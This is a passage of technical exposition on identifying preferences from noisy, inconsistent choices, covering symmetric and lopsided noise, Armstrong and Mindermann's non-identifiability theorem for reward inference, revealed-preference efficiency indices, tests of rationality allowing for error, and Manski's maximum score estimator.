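Pairs with rarer mistakes are more informative. If A beats B and B beats C 95 per cent of the time, the logit link predicts that C beats A once in 362 comparisons, and the probit link predicts once in about 2,000. If the 95 per cent rates are known, fewer than 3,000 comparisons of A and C can separate these predictions. But at such low error rates, other kinds of mistakes start to matter. A probit shopper who also pressed the wrong button once in every 400 to 450 comparisons would choose C over A about as often as a logit shopper.

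The link function could also have a shape other than logit or probit. If the observer knows only that the same symmetric link function applies to every pair, A must beat C between 70 and 100 per cent of the time. The observer can then tell from the 60 and 95 per cent rates which gap is larger, but the ratio of the larger gap to the smaller could be any number above 1.

### Reversal: when the usual choice is the worse one

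These calculations depend heavily on the noise being symmetric. Suppose instead that the noise averages zero but is lopsided. Basket A is truly better than B by 1. The noise changes this gap by −2 on 60 per cent of occasions and by +3 on the other 40 per cent, so its average is −1.2 + 1.2 = 0. With the noise included, the gap is either −1 or 4, so the shopper chooses A only 40 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes symmetric noise will wrongly conclude that B is better.

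*Time will tell* states the general result, which it describes as well known among specialists. If the noise in each pair can have any distribution with an average of zero, and the agent sometimes chooses each option, then the choice frequencies do not identify its preference between any two options. A frequency measures how often the difference in value plus noise is positive, whereas the preference depends on whether the average of that sum is positive. For example, suppose B is better than A by 1, but the noise favours A by 2 on 99 per cent of occasions and B by 198 on the other 1 per cent. The noise averages zero, yet the agent chooses A 99 per cent of the time.

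This example needs a rare and enormous error, which an analyst may have good reason to rule out. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the agent takes the worse option with frequency p, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality limits the true gap between the options to σ√((1 − p)/p), or about a tenth of σ at p = 0.99. An analyst who can bound σ can therefore bound how much worse a frequently chosen option is than the alternative. If the noise has a median of zero, the agent cannot choose the worse option more often than the better one, which is why many estimators for binary choices assume a zero median.

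*Time will tell* also gives an example of reversal with less extreme numbers. An agent chooses between $1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. The utility of m dollars is m raised to the power α, and α varies between occasions, with every value from 0.4 to 1.4 equally likely. The agent takes the lottery only when α exceeds 1, which happens 40 per cent of the time. Yet the lottery's utility is about 0.05 higher on average, because it can exceed the dollar's by as much as 2.31 but never falls short by more than 0.83.

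The reversal in the second example depends on the choice of units, which gives $1 a utility of 1 for every value of α. If we instead give $20 a utility of 1 each time, the agent makes the same choices, but the average gap becomes −0.05 and the reversal disappears. When the noise comes from changing tastes, average utility has no definite meaning until the analyst decides how to compare utilities across occasions. The general result still holds for errors around a fixed utility function.

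### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

In all these cases the agent maximised utility plus noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop even that assumption. A reward function R describes the agent's preferences by assigning a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The agent's policy π specifies which action it takes in each situation. A planner p is the decision procedure, including all the agent's biases, that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows π perfectly and wants to find p and R such that p(R) = π.

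The agent's policy π cannot be split uniquely into a reward function and a planner. Any reward function reproduces the behaviour exactly when paired with a planner that follows π regardless of the reward, so behaviour alone rules out no reward function. An assistant that acts on the agent's behalf therefore has no safe policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, for some reward function it falls short of the best achievable result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

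Scientists with more explanations than they can test usually prefer the simpler ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether that would help here. They measure how simple a pair is by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They construct three absurd pairs that are easy to describe once π is given. In the first, the agent follows π and values nothing. In the second, it takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else. In the third, it takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else.

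These pairs are almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Suppose that simplest pair takes k bits to describe. Computing π by applying its planner to its reward function adds only a few bits, and building one of the absurd pairs from π adds a few more. Each absurd pair therefore takes at most k + c bits, where c is small in any reasonable programming language. The true pair takes at least k bits, so it can be at most c bits shorter than an absurd pair.

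A fourth construction reverses both parts of the true pair. Define −p as the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Applied to the shopper, this gives someone with utility −u, who dislikes what the original shopper likes but always picks the worst affordable basket. Both shoppers spend $30 of their $50 on bread. Their descriptions differ by two minus signs, so they are about equally simple. A preference for short programs might slightly favour one description, but which one depends on the programming language. Observing more behaviour cannot strengthen or weaken the case for either, because both always predict the same choices.

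The paper's appendix gives a less artificial example of the reversal, from poker. A player with a full house calls a bet from a confident opponent. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter her opponent by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. Watching her play when she knows his cards might show which one she has, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that such judgements about people already rely on many assumptions about how they think.

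They prove the results about the absurd and reversed pairs for programming languages in which the required operations are short. The proof needs some such condition because a language could represent the true pair by a single symbol, which would make it the simplest. It remains a conjecture that the pair people would recognise as correct is much more complex than the absurd ones. One argument for this is that the correct pair must describe every bias in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Another argument is that people disagree about what counts as rational, so behaviour alone does not determine which actions are mistakes.

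The conjecture is open to doubt because the effects of social security numbers are also part of the agent's behaviour, so any program that generates π has to reproduce them. The shortest such program might well do so by using the correct planner and reward function. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, stress that the pair contains more information than the policy. This follows because several pairs fit the same policy, but it does not show that the correct pair needs a much longer program. If the conjecture is false, the correct pair might even be the simplest. The reversed pair would still be within c bits of it, so simplicity would remain a weak guide to whether the agent wants something or its opposite.

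Other definitions of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann find that the pair with no reward still counts as simple under measures that include a program's running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three absurd pairs, but they expect that other absurd pairs could divide the complexity between the two in any proportion.

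They conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, by which they mean assumptions about the planner or the reward function that cannot be learned from observation. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) likewise argues that any method based on behaviour alone depends on strong assumptions about how rewards produce behaviour. It also describes earlier work that learned this connection from agents whose reward functions were known. That approach needs a source of information about rewards other than behaviour, and a reason to think that new agents make decisions in the same way.

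### How far the theorem reaches for a rational agent

Assuming that an agent is rational apart from noise is already a normative assumption. It requires the planner to maximise utility plus a random term, which excludes the reversed pair. In the logit model, multiplying both the utility gap and the spread s by 2 leaves every choice probability unchanged, and so does multiplying both by −1. Multiplying by −1 gives the reversed pair, which is ruled out by requiring s to be positive. An observer cannot test this requirement from choices alone without also knowing something about the utility function, such as that the shopper prefers more bread to less.

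Two assumptions also exclude the absurd pairs. Local non-satiation, which Afriat's theorem requires, excludes the agent that values nothing. The second assumption is that the shopper's utility depends only on the basket, not on the prices or the other baskets available. It excludes the agent that values doing what it does, because that agent's utility changes with the situation. When choices are exact, two receipts can contradict these assumptions.

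Unrestricted noise undoes much of this. We can give the shopper any utility function and, in every choice problem, add an error large enough to make the recorded basket score highest. Every utility function then fits the choices, as it did with the planner that ignored rewards. Requiring the noise to average zero helps only when the choices are unanimous. If the shopper takes A every time, the noisy utility gap between A and the alternative is always positive, so its average, which equals the true gap, is positive and A is better. This argument fails if the shopper takes A only 99 per cent of the time, as the reversal example showed. Armstrong and Mindermann's agents always take the same action in the same situation, so if the noise averaged zero, an observer could identify an agent's best action in each situation, but not how the other actions compare.

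*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar limit for an agent that is still learning what is good for it. The paper assumes only that the agent has no regret in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall from the best course of action goes to zero. In general, an observer can then identify only the agent's preferred action in each state. If the agent instead makes logit errors, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the agent visits each state. Because the agent makes small mistakes more often than large ones, mistakes with a known distribution reveal how strongly it prefers one action to another, which perfect choices do not. The paper notes that perfect logit behaviour is itself a strong assumption, since the agent would have to know its own rewards exactly.

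An analyst can assume something about the noise without assuming its full distribution. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) describes an approach in which the analyst starts from the data alone, adds assumptions one at a time, and reports how each changes the identified set. Suppose the shopper chooses A over B and B over C 70 per cent of the time. If we know only that the noise averages zero, every ranking of the three baskets remains possible. If the noise is also symmetric within each pair, A must be better than B and B better than C, but either gap could be the larger. If the same symmetric link function applies to all pairs, the two gaps are equal. If that function is the logit, the model also predicts that the shopper will choose A over C 84.5 per cent of the time.

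The table lists, for each feature of the noise, what we can no longer identify about the agent's preferences when that feature is unknown. The rows on spread and shape assume that the noise is symmetric within each pair.

| Unknown feature of the noise | Example | What the observer loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (location) | A bread display makes θ = 0.6 look like θ = 0.7 | The value of θ, and possibly the ranking | A range for θ, if the analyst can bound the average |
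| Spread, the same in every problem (scale) | A gap of 1 with spread 1 looks like a gap of 2 with spread 2 | The absolute strength of preferences, and comparisons between agents | The ranking and the ratios of gaps |
| Spread, different in each problem | A over C at 73 per cent and B over C at 88 per cent do not rank A and B | The ratios of gaps, and some rankings of untested pairs | The ranking within each tested pair, and what follows from it by transitivity |
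| Shape, the same in every problem | Rates of 60 and 95 per cent imply gaps in a ratio of 7.3 or 6.5 | The ratios of gaps, and exact predictions for new pairs | The ranking, and which of two gaps is larger |
| Shape, different in each problem and possibly lopsided, with an average of zero | The shopper takes the better basket 40 per cent of the time | The ranking | Rankings from unanimous choices |
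| Everything, including whether the agent seeks or avoids utility | The reversed pair (−p, −R) | Even the difference between liking and disliking | A description of the behaviour |

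## Testing whether noise alone explains inconsistent choices

Before estimating a utility function, an analyst should check whether a rational agent who sometimes errs could have produced the record. Testing the generalised axiom isn't enough. Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, proves that if a rational agent's recorded choices contain random error and the budgets vary suitably, the probability that the choices pass an exact test of rationality falls to zero as their number grows. A long enough record will therefore almost certainly fail, whether the agent is slightly careless or has no stable preferences. The analyst also needs to know how badly the record fails and whether plausible errors could explain the failure.

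### Afriat's efficiency index

In 1972 Afriat proposed a measure of how far purchases depart from utility maximisation. Of the two receipts that violated the axiom earlier, one was for one loaf and four bags of coffee, with bread at $1 and coffee at $2. The other was for four loaves and one bag, with the prices reversed. Each basket cost $9 when the other would have cost $6.

Afriat's idea was to ignore comparisons with baskets that were only a little cheaper. For a number e between 0 and 1, we treat the purchase xᵢ as at least as good as y only if

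e pᵢ·xᵢ ≥ pᵢ·y,

and as strictly better only if the inequality is strict. Setting e = 1 gives the ordinary axiom, and lowering e discards comparisons until the cycles disappear. The efficiency index is the highest e at which some well-behaved utility function fits. For these receipts, both comparisons set 9e against 6. If e exceeds 2/3, each basket is still strictly better than the other, which is impossible. At e = 2/3, each is only at least as good as the other, so the shopper could be indifferent. The index is therefore 2/3.

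The utility function min{b + 2c, 2b + c} fits at this level. It gives both baskets a utility of 6, which the shopper could have reached for $6 on either occasion. Judged by this function, the shopper wasted a third of each budget. Under any other well-behaved utility function, the larger of the two losses is at least a third. More generally, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* that an index of 0.95 means some utility function ranks every chosen basket above all baskets that were more than 5 per cent cheaper.

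### Why the index is not an estimate of the noise

The index measures wasted money rather than the size or frequency of errors, so an index of 0.95 does not mean 5 per cent noise. As noted earlier, spending $2.50 too little on bread, out of a budget of $50, lowers the shopper's utility only about as much as losing 25 cents. If every receipt contained an error of this size, 5 per cent of each budget would go to the wrong good, but the index could not fall below about 0.995. If, at each purchase, the shopper could not have afforded any of the other purchased baskets, the index is 1 however large the errors are.

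The index also depends on how many purchases are recorded. Another purchase can lower it but never raise it, so if two shoppers are equally careless, the one with a hundred purchases will tend to score lower than the one with ten. A single bad mistake can determine the index, and Dembo shows that it is not robust to such outliers.

Two common alternatives also have problems. Hal Varian's index allows a separate cut to each budget. In the example, cutting one budget by just over a third removes the cycle, whichever budget the analyst cuts. Dembo finds that Varian's index is not well identified when choices contain errors. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of choices that are consistent with one another. Dembo shows that it underestimates the error rate. If the agent's true choices are rational, deleting every error leaves a consistent record. The index deletes only as many choices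 as consistency requires, which is never more than the number of errors and often fewer.

Similar caution applies to any method that looks for the smallest errors that would explain the data. *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program* (Banzhaf 2026) shows that for choices among separate alternatives, efficiency adjustments are equivalent to the additive errors of a random utility model. Any candidate utility function can fit the data with some set of errors, so Banzhaf picks the function that needs the smallest ones. In a survey about restoring ecosystems in the southern Appalachians, the average size of these errors was about $0.75, compared with about $75 in a conventional logit model, and 97 per cent of observations needed no error. The respondents' actual errors may have been larger, because the method chooses the utility function that makes the errors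 as small as possible.

If the efficiency index measured a personal level of noise, people who scored well in one setting should score well in another. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. They calculated one score from each customer's meat and vegetable purchases over 24 months and another from 22 investment decisions the same customer made in an experiment. The two scores were uncorrelated, and the same was true for three other consistency indices. Scores from different tasks within an experiment were moderately correlated. An analyst therefore has little reason to assume that someone who scores well in an experiment will make supermarket choices with little noise.

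An index below 1 need not indicate random errors at all. Dziewulski (2021), in *A comprehensive revealed preference approach to approximate utility maximisation*, studies a boundedly rational agent like the one defined earlier, but lets the margin δ(y) depend on the rejected option y. The agent accepts x if, for every available y,

u(x) + δ(y) ≥ u(y).

Such an agent may be unable to notice small differences, or may not find a slightly better option worth the effort of switching. It may therefore be indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, yet clearly prefer A to C. Dziewulski shows that this model is closely related to Afriat's index, and that an analyst can still recover some of the agent's true preferences. But the deviations result from the margin, so they would not average out over repeated choices as random noise might.

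### Inconsistent choices or the wrong family?

Analysts usually want a utility function with a few meaningful parameters, but such a function rarely fits every choice. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2014), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, split the misfit into the part that any utility function would have and the part that comes from the chosen parametric family.

They start with a candidate utility function u. For each purchase, they find the smallest sum that would have bought an equally good basket at the same prices, as judged by u, and divide it by what the agent spent. If this ratio is vᵢ, the agent wasted a share 1 − vᵢ of the budget by the lights of u. The analyst then combines these shares into a single number M(u), for example by taking their average or the largest of them. Halevy and colleagues prove that the lowest possible M(u), over all continuous and locally non-satiated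 utility functions, equals Varian's inefficiency index, which depends only on the choices. For any parametric family, it follows that

lowest M(u) in the family = Varian's index + remainder.

Varian's index measures how inconsistent the choices are, and is zero if they satisfy the generalised axiom of revealed preference. The remainder, which can't be negative, measures how misspecified the family is.

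For a utility function u in the logarithmic family, M(u) is the largest share of spending wasted. In the pair of receipts that satisfied the axiom, the shopper spent $6 each time. The best-fitting θ is 0.5, which makes the two baskets equally good. The cheapest equally good basket would have cost $5.66 on either occasion, so the waste is 5.7 per cent. All of it counts as misspecification because another utility function fits perfectly. In the swapped receipts, the shopper spent $9 each time. The best θ is still 0.5 and the cheapest equally good basket still costs $5.66, so the waste is 37.1 per cent. No utility function could bring this below 33.3 per cent, so only the remaining 3.8 percentage points count as misspecification.

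The remainder can also contain noise, so "misspecification" is too definite a name for it. A shopper with θ = 0.5 would spend $3 of each $6 budget on bread. If random errors changed this to $4 on one occasion and $2 on the other, they would produce the consistent receipts above. The split would then count the entire misfit as misspecification, even though the family is correct. Noise that creates no cycle always ends up in the remainder, so noise can be high even when the inconsistency score is low.

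The method is more informative for comparing families. Varian's index is the same for every family, so any difference in total misfit comes from the remainder. Halevy and colleagues apply the method to laboratory choices under risk that Choi and colleagues collected in 2007. They compare expected utility with a more general model in which people may give extra weight to disappointing or pleasing outcomes. They judge expected utility a reasonable approximation for between a third and a half of the subjects. For several subjects, minimising M(u) instead of the squared distance between actual and predicted choices reversed the conclusion about which outcomes received the extra weight.

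### Finding the erroneous choices

Dembo takes a more direct approach and estimates how often the agent errs. In Dembo's model, each recorded choice is the agent's true choice with probability 1 − π and a random error with probability π. The true choices are rational, so they never contradict each other. If we draw a dot for each choice and a line between any two that contradict each other, as the two $9 receipts do, then every line must have an error on at least one end.

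If two choices contradict each other, nobody can tell from those two alone which one is the error. More choices can help. If one choice contradicts five others that are consistent with one another, either that choice is an error or all five of the others are. When errors are independent and one choice in ten is an error, the single error is 9⁴ = 6,561 times as likely in advance as the five errors. Dembo uses the pattern of contradictions to build a classifier that flags some of the errors. An analyst can then check whether the flagged choices have something in common, such as the conditions under which the agent made them.

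Some errors can't be detected because they don't contradict any other choice. How often this happens depends on which wrong options the agent tends to pick, so Dembo must make further assumptions about the distribution of errors to estimate the total error rate π. For the 47 subjects in the same laboratory data, the middle half of the estimated error rates lie between 5 and 14.5 per cent.

These rates describe how often subjects erred if they were rational underneath, so they can't be used to test whether the subjects were rational. The model also suits occasional blunders better than constant imprecision. If every one of a shopper's receipts is off by a few cents, the shopper's error rate in the model is 100 per cent, even if none of the errors matters. Dembo notes that the model poorly describes persistent errors such as rounding and under-reporting.

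### A test that allows for measurement error

Aguiar and Kashaev developed a statistical test of rationality for groups of consumers. Suppose a household reports basket xᵢ in period i but actually bought x*ᵢ = xᵢ − wᵢ. The analyst sees neither the true basket x*ᵢ nor the error wᵢ. If the household is rational, its true baskets satisfy the Afriat inequalities, but the reported ones may not.

Every household may have a different utility function, and its errors may depend on its tastes. But unrestricted errors could reconcile any record with rationality, so Aguiar and Kashaev add a moment restriction, meaning a condition on an average. For household surveys, they use

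E[pᵢ·wᵢ] = 0 in each period.

This means households report their total spending correctly on average. They may all exaggerate how much bread they buy, as long as they understate other purchases by the same amount on average. The restriction has some empirical support, since average total spending in Danish and Swedish household surveys matches official registers. Aguiar and Kashaev apply it to Spanish households, for which they had no such check.

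The analyst must then find out whether any distribution of errors and utilities satisfies both the inequalities and the moment restriction. There are infinitely many distributions to consider, but a result that Susanne Schennach published in 2014 makes the search manageable. If any distribution works, so does one from a much smaller family, with one unknown number γᵢ for each moment restriction (or at least some sequence from this family comes arbitrarily close). The test then has four steps:

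1. For each household, draw many candidate sets of errors from a convenient starting distribution, and keep only those for which the corrected baskets satisfy the inequalities.
2. Calculate the error in total spending, pᵢ·wᵢ, for each period in each remaining draw. Average these errors over the draws, giving each draw a weight proportional to exp(Σᵢ γᵢ pᵢ·wᵢ).
3. Average the results over all n households. This gives a vector h(γ) with one entry per period. Let Ω(γ) be the estimated covariance matrix of the households' results.
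4. Choose γ to make the following statistic as small as possible:

T = n h(γ)′ Ω(γ)⁻¹ h(γ).

If rational households with errors of the permitted kind produced the data, some γ should bring h(γ) close to zero. The analyst rejects rationality if T exceeds the critical value of a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per moment restriction. With four periods and a 5 per cent significance level, the critical value is 9.49.

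The Spanish data cover 185 single people and 2,004 couples, who reported their spending in 17 categories for four consecutive quarters between 1985 and 1997. Aguiar and Kashaev tested whether each household has a stable utility function and discounts the future at a constant rate, which is a stricter hypothesis than the generalised axiom. It replaces the free numbers λᵢ in the Afriat inequalities with values that depend only on interest rates and the household's discount factor. When the test did not allow for error, 84 per cent of the singles and 90 per cent of the couples failed. When it did, the statistic for singles was 6.48 (p = 0.166), so they could not reject the model. For couples it was 71.0, and they rejected the model decisively.

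Aguiar and Kashaev suggest that couples appear inconsistent because two people with different preferences make decisions together. Their failure to reject an extended model that gives each partner separate preferences supports this. But sample size is a simpler explanation for at least part of the contrast between couples and singles. The test statistic is proportional to the number of households, and its value per household is 0.035 in both groups. At that value, a sample of 185 couples would have given a statistic of about 6.6, which is also too small to reject the model. In some of Aguiar and Kashaev's simulations of couples with separate preferences, the test rejects the model only about 72 per cent of the time, even with a sample of 2,000. The result for singles is therefore weak evidence that they behave more consistently than couples.

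The conclusion also depends on the moment restriction. Aguiar and Kashaev strongly rejected constant discounting when they required errors in the quantity of each good, rather than errors in total spending, to average zero.

The same sensitivity appears in their laboratory application, which tests ordinary utility maximisation. In an experiment by Ahn and colleagues, 154 people each made 50 decisions about how to divide tokens among three assets, and only 13 per cent passed the exact test. Aguiar and Kashaev first assumed that subjects made mistakes in carrying out their choices, with an average error of zero in each quantity. The statistic was 299, well above the critical value of 180, so such mistakes alone could not explain the choices. They then assumed that subjects misread the prices, but with errors that averaged zero. The statistic fell to 18, far below even 150, the mean of the chi-square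 distribution used to set the critical value, so misread prices can explain the inconsistencies.

Independent evidence supports the assumption about slips more directly than the one about misread prices. In another experiment, 23 subjects had to click on a target on a budget line, and their average error did not differ significantly from zero. Aguiar and Kashaev had only indirect evidence about misread prices, from a task in which subjects located points on a graph. Their result shows that misread prices could reconcile the choices with utility maximisation, but not that they caused the inconsistencies.

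### When choices contradict valuations

Inconsistencies also arise when researchers measure the same preference in two ways. They might ask people to choose between $14 for certain and an even chance of $30, and separately ask what certain sum they value as much as the lottery. Since experiments by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in 1971, researchers have often found that people favor the safer option more often when choosing than when stating valuations. Some concluded that people have no stable preferences, others that at least one of the methods is biased. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) examines whether noise could produce the same pattern.

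In this model, a person has a stable value y* for the lottery. When choosing between the lottery and a sure sum y, the person takes the sum if y exceeds y* + ε, where ε is the noise in choices. When asked to value the lottery, the person reports y* + η, where η is the noise in valuations. The two noise terms may have different distributions. We can compare the share of people who choose the sure sum with the share who report a value below it.

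If both kinds of noise only have to average zero, any combination of shares strictly between 0 and 100 per cent is possible. Suppose a person values the lottery at $13. When they choose between it and a sure $14, noise raises this value to $15 in 30 per cent of choices and lowers it to $12.14 in the other 70 per cent, so they usually take the $14. When they state a valuation, noise raises the value to $15 in 70 per cent of cases and lowers it to $8.33 in the other 30 per cent, so they usually value the lottery above $14. The noise averages zero in both tasks and the preference never changes, yet the person's usual choice contradicts their usual valuation.

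As with the earlier reversals, symmetric noise rules this out for any one person. But experiments usually report averages over many people, and average choices can still disagree with average valuations. Suppose half the group values the lottery above $14 and reports this accurately, but chooses almost at random. The other half values it below $14 and chooses accurately, but reports almost random valuations. About 75 per cent of the group will then choose the $14, while only about 25 per cent will report a valuation below $14.

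Further assumptions rule out more combinations of shares. If noise is independent of preferences, people who like the lottery can't be noisy in one task while people who dislike it are noisy in the other. If preferences are also symmetric around their mean, both shares must be on the same side of 50 per cent. The shares must be equal only if the noise is identical in both tasks. Earlier studies tested for equal shares.

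O'Donoghue and colleagues applied these tests to 323 earlier experiments and 424 more recent ones in which the same people made choices and gave valuations. The table shows the share of experiments in which the tests reject stable preferences at the 5 per cent level under each set of assumptions.

| Assumptions about noise and preferences | Combinations of shares that stable preferences allow | Earlier experiments rejected | Recent experiments rejected |
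|---|---|---|---|
| Noise averages zero | Any | None possible | None possible |
| Each person's noise is symmetric | Shares up to 50 percentage points apart | 3% | 0% |
| Noise is symmetric and independent of preferences | About two thirds of all combinations | 9% | 0.5% |
| Preferences are symmetric as well | Both shares on the same side of 50% | 20% | 12% |
| Noise is identical in both tasks | Equal shares only | 67% | 55% |

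Most of the apparent evidence against stable preferences therefore relies on the assumption that choices and valuations are equally noisy, which there is good reason to doubt. If preferences are stable, O'Donoghue and colleagues' estimates imply that choices are considerably noisier than valuations. More noise pulls the share of people who prefer the sure sum towards 50 per cent. When the sure sum is below the average valuation of the lottery, that share should be less than half, so noisier choices make the sure sum look more popular than valuations do. In the recent experiments, about 70 per cent of the observations involved a sure sum below the average valuation. Under stable preferences, this would tend to produce the familiar pattern, which appeared in 80 per cent of those experiments.

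Failing to reject stable preferences is not strong evidence for them, because at least half of all possible combinations would pass the tests. The recent experiments permit sharper tests because they link each person's choice to their own valuation. Consider people who report a value of $14 when the population average is $13. Some of them reported too high a value by chance, so their true values will tend to be closer to $13, and more than half should choose the sure $14. If the average is $15, fewer than half should. O'Donoghue and colleagues sorted such observations into 40 groups, and only 22 fitted the prediction. When the sure sum was below the average valuation, 55 per cent of people chose it, although the model predicts less than half.

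They also estimated a model in which preferences and both kinds of noise follow normal distributions. This lets an analyst estimate a lottery's average value once from choices and once from valuations. The two averages differed significantly in 65 or 69 of 84 sets of experiments, depending on the estimation method. But choices showed more risk aversion in about half of the sets, and valuations in the other half. Choices tended to be more cautious than valuations when people compared a sure sum with a two-outcome lottery, and less cautious when the lottery had three outcomes. When people compared two lotteries, neither choices nor valuations were consistently more cautious.

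These rejections may reflect a failure of the assumptions about noise and heterogeneity rather than preferences that change with the method of asking. Both the linked test and the normal model require symmetric distributions, but the median valuation was $2.77 above the mean, which suggests asymmetry.

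## Estimating from either-or choices

An analyst who attributes an agent's inconsistencies to noise can estimate the agent's utility function. But as the tests of stable preferences showed, strong assumptions about the noise can determine the conclusion. Either-or choices allow the much weaker assumption that the agent picks the better option in each pair more than half the time, with a probability that may vary from pair to pair.

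### What a majority of choices reveals

Let g = u(x; θ) − u(y; θ) be the utility difference between two options, and let e be the noise in the comparison, so that the agent picks x when g + e > 0. The median restriction requires e to have a median of zero for every pair, so that the noise favours x half the time and y half the time. Suppose x is better, so g is positive. The agent then picks x whenever e is above −g. This includes every occasion on which the noise favours x, which is half of them, and also the occasions on which it favours y by less than g. As long as such small errors sometimes happen, the agent picks x more than half the time. The same argument works in reverse when y is better, so

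Pr(x over y) > ½ exactly when u(x; θ) > u(y; θ).

Chen, Lee and Sung (2013), in *Maximum Score Estimation of Preference Parameters for a Binary Choice Model*, point out that the restriction allows the spread of the noise to change from one choice problem to the next in ways the analyst doesn't know, and doesn't require the noise to have an average. They also give a natural reason to believe the restriction. If each option has its own random term, and swapping the two terms would leave their joint distribution unchanged, then the difference between them is symmetric around zero and so has a median of zero. The restriction fails for the bread display and for the earlier reversal example, where the noise usually favoured the worse basket.

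If the observer offers a pair of options repeatedly, the majority choice ranks them. To learn from pairs offered only once, the observer needs a family of utility functions that connects the pairs. One such family is linear, u(x; θ) = θ·ψ(x), where ψ(x) lists the features of option x and θ gives their weights. The vector z is the first option's features minus the second's. The agent usually picks the first option if θ·z is positive and the second if it is negative. As before, choices can reveal the weights only up to scale.

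The agent's choices reveal its weights θ up to a positive multiple if the options vary enough. If a rival set of weights θ′ is not a positive multiple of θ, then for some feature differences z the two disagree about which option is better. If the offers include such differences, the majority choice on them contradicts θ′. Chen and colleagues list standard conditions that guarantee this for every rival. The features must not be tied together by a fixed linear relationship, and at least one feature that matters to the agent must vary continuously over the whole range, whatever the values of the others. With a short fixed list of offers, some rivals would agree with θ on every offer, and the analyst would learn only a range of possible weights.

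For the shopper with logarithmic utility, θ is the point at which the shopper switches from choosing bread more often to choosing coffee more often. The analyst uses only whether each choice probability is above or below one half. But as Chen and colleagues note, the restriction alone does not let the analyst predict how often the shopper will choose either basket.

### Maximum score by hand

In 1975 the econometrician Charles Manski proposed an estimator based on this idea, called maximum score. It picks the weights that explain the largest number of choices. Gao and Xu (2022), in *Two-Stage Maximum Score Estimator*, write it as the θ that maximises

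(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ½) 1{θ·zᵢ ≥ 0},

where yᵢ is 1 if the agent took the first option on occasion i and 0 otherwise, and 1{·} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 when it doesn't. The true θ always predicts the more likely choice, so no other value can explain more choices on average.

Suppose the shopper answers ten offers, listed here in order of their tipping points. A value of θ predicts bread on every offer with a lower tipping point and coffee on every offer with a higher one. Any θ below 0.30 predicts coffee on every offer, so it correctly predicts the five coffee choices. As θ rises past each tipping point, the number of correct predictions goes up by one if the shopper took the basket with more bread on that offer and down by one otherwise.

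| Tipping point | Basket the shopper took | Choices explained by a θ just above this point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | More bread | 6 |
| 0.38 | More bread | 7 |
| 0.45 | More coffee | 6 |
| 0.52 | More bread | 7 |
| 0.57 | More bread | 8 |
| 0.64 | More coffee | 7 |
| 0.70 | More coffee | 6 |
| 0.76 | More bread | 7 |
| 0.83 | More coffee | 6 |
| 0.90 | More coffee | 5 |

The highest count is eight, so the estimate is any θ between 0.57 and 0.64. This estimate treats the choices at 0.45 and 0.76 as errors. Exact-choice methods would give no estimate from these data, because no θ explains all ten choices.

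The size of an error doesn't affect the count. If the mistaken bread choice had come at a tipping point of 0.99 instead of 0.76, the estimate would be the same, whereas a logit model with a constant spread would give that choice a very low probability and move θ up to raise it. But one changed answer near the true value can move the maximum score estimate a long way. Suppose the shopper had taken more coffee on the offer at 0.57. The highest count would still be eight, but two separate ranges of θ would reach it, from 0.38 to 0.45 and from 0.52 to 0.57.

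With a single unknown parameter, the analyst can just count. This becomes impractical with many weights, because the count jumps up and down as the weights change. In *Optimal Linear Discriminators for the Discrete Choice Model in Growing Dimensions*, Mukherjee, Banerjee and Ritov (2019) note that maximum score means finding the linear classifier with the fewest mistakes, which no known method can do exactly in time polynomial in the number of weights. They also describe Manski's version for more than two options, which scores a candidate by how many of the rejected options it ranks below the chosen one. This version needs the stronger assumption that better options are always more likely to be chosen. The assumption holds if swapping the random terms of any of the options leaves their joint distribution unchanged, but it can fail when attention is limited, as the example with the third basket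 showed.

### Why halving the error takes eight times the data

Suppose the tipping points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of choosing more bread is ½ when the tipping point equals θ and changes by one percentage point for every 0.01 between them. The true θ and a rival that is too high by δ predict different choices only for offers with tipping points between the two values, which are about nδ of the n offers. The true θ explains only slightly more than half of the choices on those offers, because the shopper is nearly indifferent. On average it explains nδ² more choices than the rival, with a standard deviation of about √(nδ).

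With 1,000 offers and a rival that is off by 0.1, the expected lead is 10 choices and its standard deviation is also 10, so the rival may well win by chance. Reducing the error to 0.05 with the same confidence takes 8,000 offers, which give an expected lead of 20 and a standard deviation of 20. In general, the expected lead equals its standard deviation when the rival's error δ is n^(−1/3). Jeankyung Kim and David Pollard established this cube-root rate in 1990. Halving the error takes eight times the data, compared with four times for a correctly specified logit model, whose error is proportional to n^(−1/2).

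The slow rate also makes the margin of error harder to calculate. The estimate does not follow a normal distribution even in large samples, and the ordinary bootstrap, which re-estimates θ on many random resamples of the data, gives the wrong margin of error. Analysts can instead re-estimate θ on subsamples smaller than the full dataset.

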